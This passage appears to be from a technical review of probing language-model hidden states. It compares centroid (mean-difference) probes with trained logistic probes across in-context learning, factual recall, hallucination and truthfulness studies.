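| 8 | 48.6 | 57.1 | 58.3 |

The last row isn't strictly comparable for Llama 2, because the test with eight demonstrations left out the longest texts of two datasets.

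On film reviews alone, Llama 2's score rose from 56.4 without demonstrations to 71.0 with one and 92.3 with four. A 6.9-billion-parameter model can presumably tell a friendly review from a hostile one without examples. But a bare "Label:" doesn't specify sentiment, so there is less reason for the final state to separate reviews by it. A low score without demonstrations may therefore reflect the prompt more than the model.

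GPT2-XL is the exception, and Cho and colleagues do not explain why. Its average score stays flat, but demonstrations do alter its clusters, with large gains on some tasks and large losses on others. Between zero and eight demonstrations, its score fell from 82.0 to 57.1 on news topics, but rose from 59.8 to 76.5 on film reviews and from 47.4 to 57.0 on financial news.

### Sentiment and topic at the forerunner token

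Probing only the last layer can't show at which layer the label became readable. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* fits centroids at every layer, mainly in Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers. Its six datasets cover sentiment, news topics and question types. Each prompt has four demonstrations. The centroids come from 256 training prompts per dataset and are tested on 512 others, using negative Euclidean distance as the similarity function. Because the training total is fixed, a two-label dataset has about 128 examples per class and the six-label one about 43, so the centroids are noisier on datasets with more labels, which are already harder.

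At the forerunner token (the colon in "Label:"), the probe's accuracy rose to a high level over the early layers and then stayed there.

A second measurement, which needs no labels, showed the same pattern. For each text, it takes the 64 other texts with the most similar hidden states and computes what share of them are also among the 64 that a separate sentence-embedding model rates most similar. Random lists would share 12.5%. At the forerunner token, this share rose until about layer 28, roughly a third of the way through the network, and remained high. The forerunner token gave the best match of the three kinds of token tested, ahead of the label token. The rise in centroid accuracy therefore seems to reflect a general encoding of what the text says, not only of its label.

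The information reaches the colon through attention. Llama 3 8B answered 68.6% of the queries correctly. Cutting the attention from the query's text to its forerunner token in the first quarter of the layers lowered accuracy by 13.9 percentage points, while cutting the same number of randomly chosen connections lowered it by 0.2 points. Extending the cut to all layers increased the drop to 28.4 points. Later layers evidently still draw on the text, so useful information can still arrive at the token after probe accuracy plateaus.

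Any neutral token seems able to replace the colon, as long as it comes at the same place in every example. When Cho and colleagues replaced the colon with "@" in a film-review task, the model's own accuracy went from 91.6% to 91.4%. Replacing it with "hello" lowered accuracy to 78.9%, and with "positive" to 71.5%.

The colon's position in the prompt affects its hidden state. At layer 24, two hidden states were more similar when their reviews had nearly the same number of demonstrations before them, whether the reviews were the same or different. An experimenter who compares several forerunner tokens in one prompt should therefore compute separate centroids for each, or differences in position will add to the scatter within each class.

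### The same centroids at the label tokens

Cho and colleagues found a way to probe the label token in a demonstration, even though that token reveals the answer. On two film-review datasets, they applied centroids computed at forerunner tokens to the hidden states of label tokens, once with the correct label after each review and once with the wrong one.

For example, the review "A warm, funny film without a dull scene in it." might be followed by the wrong label, "Label: negative". The embedding of the last token represents the word "negative". If the forerunner centroids still assign that token's hidden state to the positive class, the state must also contain information about the review, encoded in much the same way as at the colon.

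In the middle layers, these centroids classified the reviews with high accuracy whether the printed label was right or wrong. Their accuracy was somewhat higher than at the colon when the label was right and somewhat lower when it was wrong. Centroids computed at the label tokens had very high accuracy when the label was right and very low accuracy when it was wrong, as expected if they follow the printed word. So a label token's hidden state contains both the printed label and a copy of the review's sentiment, and a linear rule can recover either.

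The attention patterns fit this account. Almost the same number of attention heads linked a label token to the forerunner token before it whether the label was right or wrong. The copying doesn't depend on whether the label suits the text, and other tokens also receive information from their predecessors to a similar degree.

After layer 35, the forerunner centroids became less accurate at the label tokens. Cho and colleagues conclude that the two tokens stop sharing information around that layer, where the number of copying heads also declines. The drop in accuracy alone couldn't establish this, because centroids taken from one position can fail at another if the average hidden state has shifted, even when the copied sentiment remains. Success across positions is therefore much easier to interpret than failure.

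### Stopping at layer 34

If accuracy has levelled off by the middle of the network, the remaining layers are unnecessary for sorting texts into known classes. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* tests this by removing everything after layer 34 of Llama 3 70B:

| Layers used | How the label is read | Accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 | Output head | 66.19% | 1× |
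| All 80 | Centroids | 83.24% | 1.00× |
| First 34 | Output head | 49.29% | 2.16× |
| First 34 | Centroids | 84.27% | 2.38× |

The centroid version doesn't need the output head (the unembedding matrix with its label-word scores), which leaves 31.2 billion of the original 70.6 billion parameters.

With centroids, the shortened network did as well as the full one. Its 1-point lead is too small to mean much, because each figure has a standard error of about 0.7 points over 6 × 512 test prompts. With the output head, shortening the network lowered accuracy by 17 points, but it stayed above the chance level of 32.5%.

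The centroids use 256 labelled prompts per dataset, while the output head uses no labelled examples beyond the four demonstrations in the prompt, so the comparison between them is uneven. The 17-point gap at the last layer reflects both the information that the label words miss and the benefit of the extra data. One baseline for Hidden Calibration, a nearest-neighbour rule, used the same labelled examples, and the gap there was smaller, at 60.0 against 51.4 for Llama 2-6.9B. Those experiments used other models and datasets, so the two gaps are only roughly comparable.

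Labelled data probably isn't the only reason the output head did so badly at layer 34. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, propose that a model first computes the answer and then converts it into one of the label words. They tested this with two prompts. The first used the labels "true" and "false", and its correct answer was "true". The second used "cat" for "true" and "dog" for "false", and its correct answer was "dog". At one layer, they replaced the last token's hidden state in the second prompt with the one from the first.

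In Gemma-7B, the result depended on the layer. Up to layer 17, the model mostly still output "dog", so the transferred state didn't yet contain a usable answer. At layers 18 to 20, it mostly output "cat", which was neither prompt's original answer. The transferred state contained the answer "yes, this is true", and the remaining layers expressed it in the second prompt's labels. From layer 21 on, the model increasingly output "true", so the state already specified the word.

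A centroid probe could read the answers at layers 18 to 20 because it only requires them to form separate clusters, whereas the output head requires them in the form of label words. Tao and colleagues didn't use centroids, and they mainly studied tasks on which the model was at least 70% accurate, but a delay between forming the answer and converting it to a label word would produce the pattern in the table.

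Cho and colleagues applied the output head to every layer of Llama 3 8B on film-review sentiment. Accuracy rose from chance to almost 100% at around layer 18 of 32, and some intermediate layers gave higher accuracy than the last layer.

### A jump within one layer

Rana's experiment with factual questions gives a differently shaped curve. The 62 possible answers are 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports. Readability is the share of test questions for which, after whitening, the nearest centroid among those of the right kind is the one for the model's own answer.

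In all four models, readability stayed on a low plateau, jumped within a single layer and then climbed more slowly to a peak:

| Model | Layers | Onset layer | Depth | Layer before | Onset layer | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 | 47% | 32% | 71% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 20 | 71% | 28% | 67% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 26 | 62% | 35% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 10 | 62% | 35% | 74% | 86% |

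The onset layer is the first layer where readability gets at least halfway from chance to its peak, and Rana located it using only training questions. This rule would find an onset layer on any rising curve, even a smooth one, so the evidence for a sudden change is the size of the rise. Readability rises by 39 percentage points in one step for both Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B, and by 48 for Gemma-2-9B.

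The low plateau is already well above chance and stays flat until the jump. Rana suggests the early signal may come from what the model associates with a name before it retrieves the fact. Controls that used shuffled answers or the question's spelling scored lower.

For sports, the jump was only 7 to 19 points, compared with 41 to 52 for the other kinds of answer. Sports are the only answers that aren't names, but they also have the fewest candidates and only one type of question, so the experiment can't show which difference explains the smaller jump.

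Whitening rescales the hidden states separately at each layer, so it could in principle create a jump. Rana therefore also measured tightness, which uses the original states. For the answers of one kind, with centroids $c_a$ and average centroid $\bar c$, it is

$$T = \frac{\tfrac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a}\lVert c_a - \bar c\rVert^2}{\tfrac1N\sum_{i}\lVert h_i - c_{y_i}\rVert^2}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of answers, $N$ the number of test questions and $y_i$ the model's answer to question $i$. The numerator measures how far apart the centroids are, and the denominator how widely the states scatter around their own centroids. In the running example, both centroids have a squared distance of 3.25 from their midpoint, and the six states have an average squared distance of 2 from their centroids, so $T$ is about 1.6. Doubling every coordinate would leave $T$ unchanged, which matters because hidden states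 grow longer with depth.

Tightness rose 16- to 25-fold from its lowest to its highest value. On a logarithmic scale, the steps into and out of the onset layer together made up 16% to 32% of the rise, compared with only 5% to 13% for two steps if the rise had been even. The jump is therefore not just a product of whitening. But tightness kept rising for about ten layers, long after most of the gain in readability was over.

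Part of the difference arises because tightness can keep increasing after accuracy nears 100%. When the means of two classes are 4 standard deviations apart, the probe is already right 98% of the time. Doubling the distance quadruples $T$ but can add at most 2 percentage points of accuracy.

A label can be readable even when tightness, $T$, is low, because $T$ includes scatter in every direction, while accuracy depends mainly on scatter along the lines between the centroids. For example, if each of 4,096 directions has a variance of 1 and two class means are 4 apart, $T$ is only 0.001, but well-estimated centroids still give 98% accuracy.

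### Why hidden states gather at class means

Part of the explanation for the last layer lies in how language models learn. Training lowers the loss $-\log p(y \mid h)$, where $y$ is the correct next token. The change in $h$ that lowers this loss fastest is

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = u_y - \sum_v p_v\,u_v$$

This vector points towards the unembedding vector of the correct token and away from the probability-weighted average of all unembedding vectors. For every prompt that continues with "positive", it includes the term $u_{\text{positive}}$. Training changes hidden states only indirectly, through the weights, but it tends to give the final states of these prompts a common component, which moves them closer together relative to those of other prompts.

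In some classifiers this process goes almost to completion. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this in 2020, under the name neural collapse, for image classifiers trained well after they fit all their training examples. The final states of each class contract towards the class mean, and the classifier comes to make the same decisions as a nearest-centroid rule.

Wu and Papyan reported in *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) that language models only partly collapse at their top layer. There are three reasons to expect this. First, the push in the equation shrinks as the prediction improves and is very small once the correct token has a probability of 0.99, so the remaining scatter persists unless training goes on for a long time. Second, complete collapse puts all the class means at equal distances from one another, but a space with 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,097 such points, and vocabularies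 are many times larger. Third, two prompts with the same next token can differ in how certain that token is, so their final states should differ too.

More recent results also point to incomplete collapse, which leaves some scatter within each class. In *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, rotating this scatter made the centroids of Qwen3-32B more accurate.

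Clusters in the middle of the network may have a simpler explanation than neural collapse, which can't explain them because it concerns the last layer. If attention adds roughly the same vector $v_y$ to the final token of every question with answer $y$, the class means move apart by the differences between these vectors, while the scatter within each class stays the same. One such addition could make an answer readable within a single layer. Rana offers a related explanation, that the answer reaches the final token only at the onset layer, but didn't test it directly.

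In ordinary classifiers, class separation seems to grow more evenly across layers. *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning* (He and Su, 2022) reports that each layer improves separation by roughly the same factor. In that case, a 20-fold rise over 32 layers would mean about 10% per layer, or a factor of 1.2 over two layers. If instead a quarter of the rise on a logarithmic scale falls on the two steps around the onset, which is within Rana's range, separation grows by a factor of 2.1 over those two layers.

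### Gradual and sudden curves

The circuit study's curve rises over about the first third of the network, while Rana's curve jumps at between 47% and 71% of the network's depth. The two experiments differ in model size and in almost everything else, so these curves don't show that Llama 3 70B processes information gradually and smaller models suddenly.

The studies differ in both their tasks and their labels. The sentiment of a review can build up from many words, each of which may contribute at a different layer. A person's citizenship is a single fact that the model has to retrieve, and until it does, the final token's hidden state holds little information about it. For labels, Cho and colleagues use the true class of the text, while Rana uses the model's answer, which doesn't exist until the model has computed it.

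Averaging across datasets can also make sharp jumps look gradual. If six datasets each had a one-layer jump, at layers 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28 respectively, their average would climb in small steps over 20 layers. Plotting each dataset separately before averaging helps reveal such jumps.

The similarity function is another possible explanation. High-variance directions can lower the Euclidean curve at some layers with little effect on the whitened curve. An experimenter can check this without new runs by computing both curves from the same saved hidden states. Changing the labels from true classes to the model's answers also takes no new runs if the answers were saved. Changing the task requires new prompts, and it is difficult to change only one thing at a time. Rana's comparison of sports with countries, though made within a single experiment, also changed the number of candidates and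 the variety of questions.

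## Centroid probes compared with trained linear probes

With two classes, a Euclidean centroid probe and a trained linear probe differ only in how they get their weights and threshold. The centroid probe takes its weights from the mean-difference direction $c_1 - c_0$, while logistic regression fits its weights by minimizing cross-entropy loss on the training prompts. Both can use the same saved hidden states, so comparing them requires no further model runs.

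### The best direction for Gaussian classes

Suppose the two classes are equally common and their hidden states follow normal distributions with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Let $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$. A linear probe with weights $w$ reduces each state to a single number, $w \cdot h$. The class means of these numbers are $w \cdot \delta$ apart, and within each class their standard deviation is $\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}$. The signal-to-noise ratio is

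$$\text{SNR}(w) = \frac{w \cdot \delta}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}$$

With the threshold halfway between the means, accuracy is $\Phi(\text{SNR}/2)$. The AUC is $\Phi(\text{SNR}/\sqrt{2})$, one of the textbook results that Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, build on. Another is that $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ gives the highest possible ratio, which follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

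$$w \cdot \delta = (\Sigma^{1/2}w)\cdot(\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta) \le \sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}\,\sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}$ shows that no linear probe can exceed $\sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}$. A probe reaches this bound when $w$ is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, the direction used by linear discriminant analysis (equivalent to a centroid probe on whitened states).

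For example, take two coordinates that each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 within each class, and let $\delta = (1,0)$. The centroid probe uses only the first coordinate. Its signal-to-noise ratio is 1, so its accuracy is $\Phi(0.5)$, about 69%. The best direction is proportional to $(1,-0.9)$. Projecting onto it gives $h_1 - 0.9h_2$, which also has class means 1 apart, but its variance is only $1 + 0.81 - 1.62 = 0.19$. The ratio rises to $1/\sqrt{0.19} \approx 2.29$ and accuracy to 87%.

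The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, so it can't predict the label by itself, but it helps because it shares most of the first coordinate's noise. For example, the first coordinate might depend on both the sentiment and the length of a review, and the second only on its length. Subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first then removes most of the effect of length. If the class means are $(0.5,0)$ and $(-0.5,0)$, the centroid probe misclassifies a positive review with the state $(-0.3,-1)$ because its first coordinate is below zero. The best rule gives the review a score of $-0.3 - 0.9(-1) = 0.6$ and classifies it correctly.

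More labelled prompts would not close this gap, because the example already uses the true class means. As the correlation approaches 1, the best rule approaches 100% accuracy while the centroid probe stays at 69%.

Correlated noise doesn't always put centroids at a disadvantage. If $\delta$ lies along a principal component of the scatter within classes, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ points in the same direction as $\delta$. With the same covariance matrix and a mean difference of length 1 along $(1,-1)$, both rules reach 94%. Along $(1,1)$, both reach 64%. The direction $(1,0)$ lies midway between these components, which is the worst case. Kantorovich's inequality gives the general limit:

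$$\frac{\text{SNR}(\delta)}{\text{SNR}(\Sigma^{-1}\delta)} \ge \frac{2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}\lambda_{\max}}}{\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max}}$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest variances along the principal components. In the example they are 0.1 and 1.9, and the limit is 0.44, exactly the ratio of 1 to 2.29. If the largest variance is 100 times the smallest, the centroid probe's signal-to-noise ratio can be as low as a fifth of the best one.

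### How training turns the direction

Logistic regression never computes $\Sigma$, but with enough data from these Gaussian classes its weights approach the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. If the weights start at zero, training first moves them along the mean-difference direction. A probe with zero weights and no offset gives every prompt a probability of ½. With equal numbers of prompts in each class, the first gradient step is proportional to

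$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(y_i - \tfrac12\right)h_i = \tfrac14\,(c_1 - c_0)$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for positive prompts and 0 for negative ones. Later steps give more weight to the prompts that the probe still gets wrong, and this turns the weights away from the line between the centroids. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that a logistic direction draws on all the training states and so can separate classes better when their means don't give the best separation.

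Most trained probes also use L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector. In logistic regression, a very strong penalty keeps the weights close to the mean-difference direction, which the centroid probe uses, and a weaker penalty lets them move away from it. With one example per class, the penalised probe has the same boundary as the centroid probe, halfway between the two states.

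### What one result implies about the other

The centroid rule is linear, so high centroid accuracy on held-out prompts shows that a linear rule can recover the label. Another linear rule may still succeed when centroid accuracy is low. In the correlated example, an experimenter who tried only centroids would measure 69% accuracy and miss the linear rule that reaches 87%.

A weaker inference works in the other direction. If some linear rule separates the training states perfectly, then $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for every positive state and negative for every negative one. The same must hold for their averages:

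$$w \cdot c_1 + b > 0 > w \cdot c_0 + b$$

The centroids therefore can't coincide, but they may still be of little use for classification. For example, if the positive states are $(11,10)$ and $(-9,-10)$ and the negative states are $(9,10)$ and $(-11,-10)$, the rule $h_1 - h_2 > 0$ classifies all four correctly. The centroids are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, so the centroid probe uses only the sign of $h_1$ and gets two of the four right, no better than guessing.

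The centroid probe can do even worse when the distribution within each class is skewed. Suppose three positive states are at $(-1,-2)$ and one is at $(7,6)$, while three negative states are at $(1,2)$ and one is at $(-7,-6)$. The centroids are still $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and the rule $h_1 - h_2 > 0$ still classifies every state correctly, but the centroid probe now gets only two of the eight right.

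If the centroids coincide exactly, logistic regression cannot achieve a lower loss than a constant prediction. For each class, the loss is a convex function of $w \cdot h + b$, so the average loss over the class is at least as large as the loss at the class's mean. Both classes have the same mean, so always predicting the output at that mean gives a loss that is no higher.

This affects how to read a common experiment, in which researchers delete the mean-difference direction from the hidden states and fit the probe again. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) did this for probes that detect hallucinated answers. The AUC fell from 0.928 to 0.499, which they cite as evidence that a single mean difference dominates the signal. But deleting this direction makes the training centroids coincide, so a linear probe trained by cross-entropy must drop to about chance,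 however the states are arranged. In the correlated example, the deletion would leave only the second coordinate, and accuracy would fall to 50%, even though adding that coordinate to the first raised accuracy from 69% to 87%. The experiment therefore shows that a linear probe needs the mean difference, but not how much the other directions contribute, which Lee and colleagues measure separately.

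### Fitting noise and learning the task

A trained probe can also fit noise because its weights are free to vary. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 states if the states are in general position. It can therefore reach 100% training accuracy on 2,000 prompts with random labels.

A centroid probe can't give extra weight to difficult prompts, since each of the $n$ prompts in a class contributes $1/n$ of the centroid. If the noise is equal and independent in $d$ directions, the probe's training accuracy on random labels is about $\Phi(\sqrt{d/2n})$. With 1,000 prompts per class, this is 92% for $d = 4{,}096$ and 65% for $d = 300$. Averaging limits overfitting but doesn't prevent it. Testing on held-out prompts exposes the overfitting in both probes, because their accuracy there stays at 50%.

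Held-out accuracy is less helpful when the probe itself learns the task from other information in the hidden states. Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech. The hidden state identifies the word, so a flexible probe could memorise that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb. It would then do well on new sentences made of familiar words, even if the model did not represent parts of speech.

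In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control task that gives every word a random label and keeps it wherever the word occurs. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy on the real task.

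For film reviews, the control could give all reviews of the same film one randomly chosen label, with every film appearing in both the training and test sets. A probe with 90% accuracy on sentiment and 60% on the control has a selectivity of 30 percentage points. If each class contains reviews of many films, a single film has little effect on the class centroid, so a centroid probe can't easily memorise the films' labels. With only one film per class, though, the probe could separate the two films and score highly on the control.

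Shuffling the labels separately for every prompt is a different test. Sun and colleagues' linear probe had an AUC of 0.500 on shuffled labels in each of their three models. This result is evidence against leaks between the training and test sets, but even a very flexible probe would get it, because shuffled labels follow no rule that carries over to new prompts.

### Hallucinated answers and other direct comparisons

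Lee and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on three datasets with 4,135 to 20,000 examples. They took the hidden state at the last token of each text and used the best layer for each model. The figures are averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset:

| Classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mean-difference direction | 0.834 |
| Linear discriminant analysis with shrinkage | 0.920 |
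| Logistic regression without regularisation | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with L2 regularisation | 0.952 |
| Full whitening, then L2 logistic regression | 0.790 |

Discriminant analysis closes 73% of the gap between the mean-difference direction and the best logistic probe. Discriminant analysis and the mean-difference direction use the same centroids, so most of the gap comes from the scatter within classes. Lee and colleagues' protocol standardises each coordinate for all methods, so large coordinates alone can't explain the gap. The low score after full whitening is consistent with noisy covariance estimates, which shrinkage is meant to correct.

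Under the Gaussian model, an AUC of 0.834 corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.37, and an AUC of 0.952 to a ratio of 2.35. With the best threshold, the accuracies would be about 75% and 88%. This loss is similar to the one in the correlated example, though the states here were not exactly Gaussian.

The label information was also spread over many coordinates. A logistic probe on 100 randomly chosen coordinates had an AUC of 0.840, about the same as the mean-difference direction using all coordinates. On the full hidden state, L2 logistic regression matched or beat twelve more elaborate classifiers. These results come from a controlled setting with paired factual and hallucinated examples, and Lee and colleagues don't claim they apply to every kind of hallucination detection.

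Other recent comparisons on true and false statements also favour trained probes. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports the highest accuracy for logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which maximises the gap between the classes. Mean-difference probes had "reasonable" accuracy, and small neural networks did worse than the two trained linear probes. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), a trained multiclass probe called sAwMIL outperformed the mean-difference probe.

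Comparisons between centroid probes and trained linear probes are fair only if both can use the same labels. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), for instance, computes the mean-difference direction from the training set alone but selects the trained probes with an additional validation set. This is normal practice for trained classifiers, but it gives them more labelled data, which can matter when there are few examples.

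Noisy centroids can also cause a gap. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, describes this in Gemma-2-2b with 250 sentence pairs per concept. Trained probes recovered the concepts from held-out sentences with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.999. But the mean-difference directions computed from two halves of the pairs had a cosine of only 0.62 to 0.90, compared with at least 0.96 for GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-3B. The scatter in Gemma-2 also covered more directions, with a participation ratio of 20 to 78, compared with 3 to 14 in other model families.

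An unstable direction may still classify well. When the split-half test was repeated at one layer of Gemma-2-2b, the directions estimated from the two halves had an average cosine of 0.760. If the errors in the two halves are independent, each estimate has a cosine of about $\sqrt{0.760} \approx 0.87$ with the true direction. More labelled pairs would bring such estimates closer to the true direction.

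### Thirty personas in conversation

Sun and colleagues found some of the largest gaps between a trained linear probe and a distance-based rule in their experiment with 30 personas, which differed in formality, expertise, emotion and subject. On the same late-layer states as their nearest-neighbour tests, the results were:

| Method (AUC) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
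| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
| Cosine nearest neighbours | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Neighbours in 10 supervised dimensions | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| Neighbours in 10 principal components | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |

To get the supervised dimensions, Sun and colleagues stacked the linear probe's 30 weight vectors into a matrix and used a singular value decomposition to find the ten directions that accounted for most of the matrix. They then searched for nearest neighbours among the hidden states projected onto these directions. This closed 69% of the gap in Llama and 59% in each of the other models. Using ten principal components gave no gain, so reducing the number of dimensions wasn't enough by itself.

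The gain did not appear for single sentences from SST-5, a film-review dataset with five sentiment classes. On these sentences, the supervised dimensions changed AUC by −0.024 in Llama, +0.013 in Qwen and −0.063 in Mistral. For the five emotions among the personas, the gains were 0.095, 0.130 and 0.154. The sentiment test had less room for improvement because the linear probe was only 0.03 to 0.09 ahead of nearest neighbours. It also had fewer examples, but the gains for emotion stayed positive when Sun and colleagues reduced the emotion dataset to about 1,000 states.

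The contrast doesn't show that long conversations cause the gap. On the first turn alone, the supervised dimensions raised AUC for the 30 personas by 0.089 in Llama but changed it by less than 0.01 in the other two models. Each turn had only 600 states, so these estimates are less reliable than the main results.

The experiment tested nearest neighbours, not centroids, and the difference matters. A nearest-neighbour rule compares a new state with individual stored states, so noise in all 4,096 dimensions affects the result. A centroid averages out much of the noise in the stored states. A Euclidean centroid probe for 30 classes also uses at most 29 directions, so it already ignores most of the variation that the supervised projection removed. It might do considerably better than nearest neighbours here. (Nearest neighbours have an advantage of their own, which is that they can handle a class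 with several clusters.)

Label information can lie in directions with little variance, where raw distances hardly reflect it. This applies to centroid probes too, but the sizes of the gaps don't carry over. Measuring them would require running a centroid probe on the same conversations.

### Transfer to new data

Trained probes can lose their advantage when the data change. In the correlated example, the rule $h_1 - 0.9h_2$ works because the second coordinate tracks the noise in the first. If new reviews have the same class means and variances but the two coordinates are uncorrelated, the variance of the rule's output rises from 0.19 to 1.81. Its accuracy falls from 87% to 64%, while the centroid probe's stays at 69%.

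Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* provided early evidence in favour of mean differences. It fitted probes to one set of true and false statements and tested them on others. Its mass-mean probes transferred about as well as other kinds, including logistic regression. The models it studied are now about three years old, but later work still uses mass-mean probes as a standard baseline.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares logistic and mean-difference probes on medical questions written in a textbook style and in other styles, using the layer that worked best for the textbook style. The gap between the probes was small for every style except the one the paper labels "note", where the mean-difference probe scored higher in all four models, by 0.070 AUC on average. The logistic probe may have done worse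 there because it relied on correlations specific to the textbook questions, but the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

A probe that is nearly perfect on familiar data may still fail on new data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUC above 0.95 when the training and test data came from the same domain. But a probe trained on one kind of lying had an AUC of about 0.28 on other types of true and false statements, which means it tended to rank them in the wrong order. A centroid probe could fail in the same way if the difference between the class means reversed. Training on all the domains together gave high AUC on every dataset, which suggests that varied training data can matter more than the type of probe.

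### Reading a label and changing it

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark also tested the probe directions causally, by shifting hidden states along each one and measuring how much the model's true-or-false classification of a statement changed. The mean-difference direction had more effect than the logistic regression direction, even though the two kinds of probe had similar accuracy.

The best direction for reading a label can be a poor one for changing it, as the correlated example shows. Adding $(1,0)$ to every negative hidden state moves the negative class mean exactly onto the positive one. Adding $(1,-0.9)$, the best direction for reading the label, also changes the second coordinate, which represents the length of the review. That coordinate helps to read the sentiment, but changing it doesn't make a review more positive.

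Henry provides newer evidence that later layers carry the mean difference forward. In 472 combinations of model and concept, deleting this direction at selected layers reduced the separation between the classes at the final layer (the distance between the centroids divided by the scatter around them) by 66.3% on average. Deleting a random direction reduced it by 0.07%, which is expected because a random direction in thousands of dimensions overlaps very little with any particular direction. Henry didn't measure whether the models' answers changed, so the experiment shows an effect on later hidden states but not on behaviour.

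### Predicting transfer from the directions

Researchers often compare probes from two datasets by the cosine between their weight vectors. Ying and colleagues use a version that takes the scatter of the hidden states into account. For weights $u$ and $v$, the Mahalanobis cosine is

$$\text{MCS}(u,v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma_{\text{tot}}\, v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma_{\text{tot}}\, u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma_{\text{tot}}\, v}}$$

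where $\Sigma_{\text{tot}}$ is the covariance of all the states in the target dataset. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on those states. In the correlated example, the mean-difference direction and the best direction have an ordinary cosine of 0.74 but a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.59.

Ying and colleagues trained a logistic probe on one dataset and compared it with a reference probe trained on another. For truthfulness datasets in Llama-3.3-70B, the Mahalanobis cosine between the two probes predicted the first probe's AUC on the second dataset with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary cosine. They extended the test to gender classification and general language tasks, and to other layers and models. The $R^2$ was at least 0.93 in every case for the Mahalanobis cosine, but fell as low as 0.06 for the ordinary cosine.

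Their explanation uses the signal-to-noise ratio $s$ of the transferred probe on the new data. The AUC is $\Phi(s/\sqrt2)$. When the classes are far apart, the Mahalanobis cosine with the best direction is approximately $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$. Both functions rise steeply near $s=0$ and level off when $|s|$ is large, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line.

With mean-difference probes as the references, $R^2$ fell from 0.98 to 0.79. The algebra shows why. For balanced classes, $\Sigma_{\text{tot}} = \Sigma + \tfrac14\delta\delta^\top$, so the numerator of the Mahalanobis cosine is

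$$w^\top\Sigma_{\text{tot}}(\Sigma^{-1}\delta) = \left(1+\tfrac14\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta\right)(w\cdot\delta)$$

for the best direction, and

$$w^\top\Sigma_{\text{tot}}\,\delta = w^\top\Sigma\,\delta + \tfrac14\lVert\delta\rVert^2(w\cdot\delta)$$

for the mean-difference direction. The best direction leaves only the signal $w \cdot \delta$. The mean-difference direction adds $w^\top\Sigma\,\delta$, the noise that the two probes have in common. Two probes can thus agree closely because they respond to the same irrelevant variation.

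The lower figure shows that agreement with a centroid direction is a less reliable predictor of transfer. It doesn't show that centroid probes transfer badly, because the mean-difference probes were the references, not the probes being transferred. Computing a reference requires labelled target data, so an experimenter with a single centroid probe can test the probe directly on that data.

### Is a centroid probe only a degraded linear probe?

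In *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning*, Cho and colleagues defend using centroids even though logistic regression can learn the centroid rule or a better one. They say that Hidden Calibration, their centroid method, is more efficient and easier to interpret because it needs fewer examples and no gradient training. They also argue that it directly uses the way demonstrations draw hidden states of the same class together.

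The claim that centroid probes need fewer examples than trained linear probes is plausible, because a centroid probe doesn't have to estimate how noise is correlated across directions. But the paper's main experiments don't test this, since they include no trained linear probe. The argument is also weaker for a strongly regularised logistic probe, which behaves much like a centroid probe. Comparing centroid and logistic probes on the same hidden states, with 1 to 128 examples per class, would show whether the claim holds for the paper's datasets.

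Centroid probes save little time in practice by avoiding gradient training. Lee and colleagues report that cross-validating logistic probes at every layer takes about 30 seconds on one GPU for 5,000 examples, once the hidden states are available. Linear discriminant analysis also needs no gradient training.

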